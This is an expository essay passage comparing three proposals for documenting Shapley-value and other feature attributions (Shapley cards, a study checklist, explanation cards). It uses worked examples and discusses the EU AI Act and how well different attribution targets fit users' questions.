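Readers can't tell from an attribution's numbers what it was meant to measure. For the model that ignores a correlated second feature, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) seem to conflict unless readers know how the calculation handled absent features. Under three recent proposals, anyone who publishes an attribution would supply that information. All three allow one prediction to have several correct attributions.

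### The Shapley card

In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika treats a Shapley value as the answer to a question about how certain features contribute to a person getting a certain outcome, relative to a group of other people. Her Shapley card is a short form that records the features, person, outcome and comparison group used.

| Entry | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Context | Why someone produced the explanation |
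| Person | Whom it is about |
| Model | What made the prediction, and from which inputs |
| Outcome | Which output the explanation covers, and on what scale |
| Reference | Who is in the comparison group |
| Attributes | Which features, or groups of features, share the credit |
| Assumptions | How the calculation fills in absent features |
| Other | Whether the values are estimates, and how large the error is |

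Her example of a comparison group involves a student who received a B+. Suppose coursework and the exam each count for half of the overall mark, and the student got 80 for coursework and 78 for the exam, so 79 overall. The averages below are invented.

| Comparison group | Average coursework, exam | Coursework score | Exam score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F students | 40, 30 | +20 | +24 | +44 |
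| A− students | 78, 90 | +1 | −6 | −5 |
| A+ students | 98, 92 | −9 | −7 | −16 |

The exam raised her mark relative to the F students and lowered it relative to the other two groups, though her marks and the formula were the same in each comparison. Each total is the gap between 79 and the group's average overall mark, as completeness requires. The A− row is the most useful if she wants to know why she missed the next grade, because it shows that her coursework was already good enough.

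The choice of outcome determines which results count as a success. It is separate from the choice of comparison group, which supplies the replacement marks. For example, if the card explained whether she gets exactly an A− rather than her overall mark, a combination of marks that earned her an A would count as a failure.

Pliatsika tests both decisions on an invented survival show. Candidates with a muscle mass above 100 get an audition, and those at 50 or below are rejected. Between those values, men are wait-listed, but women are wait-listed only if their height is above 50 on the dataset's scale. The show rejects a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47, and her agent asks why she wasn't wait-listed. With default settings, SHAP ranks muscle mass first. When Pliatsika explains only the "maybe" outcome and compares the woman with wait-listed candidates, muscle mass contributes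 nothing and gender ranks first. Calculating the attributions from the show's rules instead of the trained network gives −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height. This fits the agent's question, since a man with the same measurements would have been wait-listed.

The card for the default explanation also gives the outcome only as f(x), without a scale, which shows how easy it is to leave something out. Under the same rules, the ranking depends on the scale. If the software codes "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2, muscle mass ranks first, with −0.36 against −0.28 for gender. If the output is the probability of "no", gender gets 0.28 and muscle mass 0.07.

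Since different configurations answer different legitimate questions, Pliatsika wants researchers to "abandon the search for a singular unique Shapley value". She considers two objections. The first is that a standard configuration would be easier for readers and would let them compare models. She replies that it would also fix a standard question, which may not be the one the reader has. The second is that disagreement comes from not knowing how the features cause one another. She replies that even with complete causal knowledge, someone must still choose a comparison group and an outcome. Both replies are convincing, but they don't show that every possible configuration answers a question somebody has.

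### A checklist for published studies

Sarpong and Commey cover explainers that don't use Shapley values as well. They describe a method by up to five choices:

- the value function
- the reference
- the path from the reference to the input, as in Integrated Gradients
- the perturbation distribution, which decides what counts as a nearby input, as in LIME
- the conservation rule, which fixes the total that a method such as DeepLIFT preserves as it works backwards through a network

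Their checklist for studies has ten items in three blocks. The first block covers the question: the model and exact output, what counts as a feature and how the display alters the scores, and the baseline or reference data. The second covers the method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling strategy, the axioms that hold and fail, and the approximation error. The third covers the evidence: a sanity check (such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised), at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

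They fill it in for a credit-risk model with 14 features, using exact interventional values and 1,000 reference rows. Under failure modes, they note that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that interventional values therefore "underattribute" their joint effect. But the values are too low only relative to some other target, which they don't name. They also report an infidelity of 0.012, although infidelity can penalise a correct Shapley value. Asking for a faithfulness score therefore helps only if the study also explains why the test suits the target.

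Their procedure for investigating disagreements is more useful. Researchers first check that two explainers used the same output and features, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure the approximation error. They report a substantive disagreement only if the explainers still differ after these checks. Likewise, Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers hide the baseline or present the result as the canonical one.

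### A card for a diagnosis

Günther and several of his co-authors on the informativeness theorems propose a different kind of disclosure in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, revised in October 2026. Those theorems show that SHAP values alone can leave a complex model's other predictions unconstrained, so the cards add facts about how the model behaves near the input.

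In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients' SHAP values for age rises to about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk generally rises with age. All three conclusions can be false. In one case, increasing the patient's age raised the SHAP value for age but lowered the prediction. This can happen because changing age also changes the other features' SHAP values. If the value for age rises by 0.2 and the value for exercise-induced chest pain falls by 0.3, the prediction falls by 0.1, but the plot for age shows only the rise.

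To make the card, the software first defines a region around the patient using the 50 most similar patients in the data. For each feature, it plots their SHAP values and fits a curve. It then varies the feature for every patient in the region, keeping everything else fixed, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of changing that feature if the lines are close together, but the card includes a warning against doing so if they are far apart.

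Two theorems support this design. The first concerns SHAP values that are stable throughout a region U, so that for every feature j

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for all x in U

where x₀ is the patient and εⱼ is a stated tolerance. By completeness, the model's output can't vary within U by more than the sum of the tolerances. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the patient's output is 0.7 and the tolerances sum to 0.2, everyone in the region must get between 0.5 and 0.9. The card then rules out some predictions, which plain SHAP values may not do.

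The second theorem gives a condition under which the plots reflect the model. If each feature's SHAP value depends almost entirely on that feature, with an average leftover variance of at most ε, then a sum of single-feature curves matches the model in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. For ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1.

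The published card gives a weaker guarantee than the first theorem would allow. The theorem requires stability at every point in the region, but the dotted lines come from the 50 patients the software checked, so a new patient in the same region could fall outside them. The region can also be large. One card, for example, covers men aged 29 to 62.

### What the AI Act requires

Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the doctor or hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the information needed to do this, which is roughly what the SHAP card supplies. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and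 the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a bank could use the provider's card when it writes to a rejected applicant.

These obligations don't apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers moved the start date for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the delayed uses. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the slow preparation of technical standards as one reason. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply. Neither article of the Act specifies which value function a provider should use, so cards could help with compliance but aren't required.

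### One loan decision

The earlier loan example had a predicted risk of 0.40, a reference value of 0.10, and Shapley values of 0.18 for debt and 0.12 for new accounts. A combined card for this example might look like this, with the remaining details invented.

| Entry | Content | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tell the applicant why her risk is higher than that of approved applicants | Shapley card |
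| Outcome | Predicted probability of default | Shapley card, checklist |
| Reference | 1,000 approved applicants, average 0.10 | Shapley card, checklist |
| Absent features | Drawn from the reference group without regard to the known features | Shapley card, checklist |
| Error | None, because the calculation is exact | Shapley card, checklist |
| Axioms | All four Shapley axioms hold for v | Checklist |
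| Evidence | Removing debt alone lowers the risk by 0.26, and removing new accounts alone lowers it by 0.20 | Checklist |
| Failure modes | The two features are correlated | Checklist |
| Valid reading | For similar applicants, cutting debt by $1,000 lowers the predicted risk by 0.01 to 0.03 if nothing else changes | Explanation card |
| Invalid reading | Clearing the debt would lower the risk by 0.18 | Explanation card |

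The applicant probably needs the last two rows most, because a lender could fill in the rows above them correctly and she could still make the mistake described in the final row.

For applicants, Günther and colleagues would rather describe a change that reverses the decision. One of their cards advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It says the advice still holds if she saves more but not if she opens a checking account, and warns that changing jobs might alter the result. That card comes from a single decision tree, where the software can read the limits of the advice directly from the branches.

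The proposals require different amounts of work. The Shapley card mostly records settings that the analyst has already chosen. Its entries are technical, and Pliatsika calls it a starting point, asking for versions that suit readers with less training. The checklist requires extra tests, but authors run them once per study, and it mainly helps reviewers and other researchers. An explanation card requires new calculations for every person. Templates can automate the wording, but someone has to design a card for each explainer and use. In return, the provider works out what the reader may conclude, so the reader doesn't have to. None of the three papers tests its form on users, so it is still unknown whether applicants or doctors would understand the cards.

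### Honest cards and flattering targets

The main objection is that a provider can disclose everything and still choose the wrong target, or the most convenient one. If someone accused the survival show of discrimination, its producers could publish the default explanation, in which muscle mass ranks above gender, and every entry on the card would be true. An expert reader might ask for a different comparison group, but a rejected candidate probably wouldn't.

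Pliatsika's own example with income data shows that a well-documented attribution can fail to answer the question asked. She asks how a higher degree would affect the salary of a 28-year-old federal employee with an associate's degree. Education gets a much higher score when the comparison group changes from the whole population to full-time federal employees with at least that degree. But neither score measures how a higher degree would change the prediction, let alone the employee's salary.

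Pliatsika recognises the gap and wants guidelines that link users' questions to settings, measures of whether an explanation answers the intended question, and research on which settings are easy to manipulate. So far, she suggests comparing with the whole population when auditing for bias and with similar people when advising someone on what to change. Comparing with the whole population can mislead. In the hiring example, being male scored just 0.10 even though the model selected only on sex, because 90% of all applicants were men. Comparing with similar people brings the reference closer to changes the person could make, but it still divides up a difference between people and doesn't test what a change would do.

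Sarpong and Commey leave readers to judge from the checklist whether an attribution suits their question. For tabular data, they do recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation between features is structural. This default is sensible when the question is about the model, but it depends on the type of data rather than on what the user wants to know.

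Günther and colleagues go furthest, because their card has to list the valid conclusions, and a bad result shows up as widely spaced dotted lines. But they suggest that, before making the card, the provider choose a region where the model is close to additive. The provider could therefore keep shrinking the region until the plot looked reliable. Deciding in advance how to choose the region would limit this.

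Regulators could limit the choice of comparison group in a similar way, for example by requiring lenders to explain every loan rejection relative to approved applicants. Pliatsika opposes a single configuration for all purposes but asks for standard configurations for particular goals, and this would be one.

### Matching questions to targets

Parts of the mapping from questions to targets already exist in separate papers. The table combines the best-supported parts.

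| User's question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Which entries separate my score from this group's scores? | Interventional Shapley values with that group as the reference |
| What does knowing this feature suggest about the output? | Conditional Shapley values |
| Which features are enough to guarantee this decision? | A sufficient set |
| What would the model do if I changed this entry? | Running the model with the changed entry |
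| Which features are associated with the disease itself? | A measure of association with the outcome |
| What should I change in my life to get a different outcome? | A causal model of the person as well as the prediction model |

Only the first two answers are additive attributions. The last two rows also require information about the world that no model card contains. This is one reason Haufe and colleagues want separate correctness criteria for each use.

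Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, fill in part of the mapping for sharing rules and call the choice of rule an understudied problem. They recommend the Owen value when features form natural groups. It divides credit among the groups, then within each group. Suppose a model returns the maximum of three features, all equal to 1, and the first two are readings from the same sensor. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. The Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the sensor doesn't get extra credit for supplying two features.

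They also describe scores for how much the output changes as more features become known, regardless of which ones. In the loan example, the average risk is 0.10 with no features known, 0.17 with one and 0.40 with both, so the first feature adds 0.07 on average and the second adds 0.23. These scores would suit a bank that wants to know how much evidence its model needs before the predicted risk changes, but an applicant could not use them to learn about her own debt.

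None of this work starts with a question in a user's own words. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post presenting Guo and colleagues' argument, asks anyone who proposes an explainer to name a task it improves and to model how people would use the explanation in that task. The three forms don't require this. The context entry on the Shapley card comes closest, but a lender could write "explain the decision to the applicant" there without finding out whether she wants to understand the rejection, challenge it or be approved next time.
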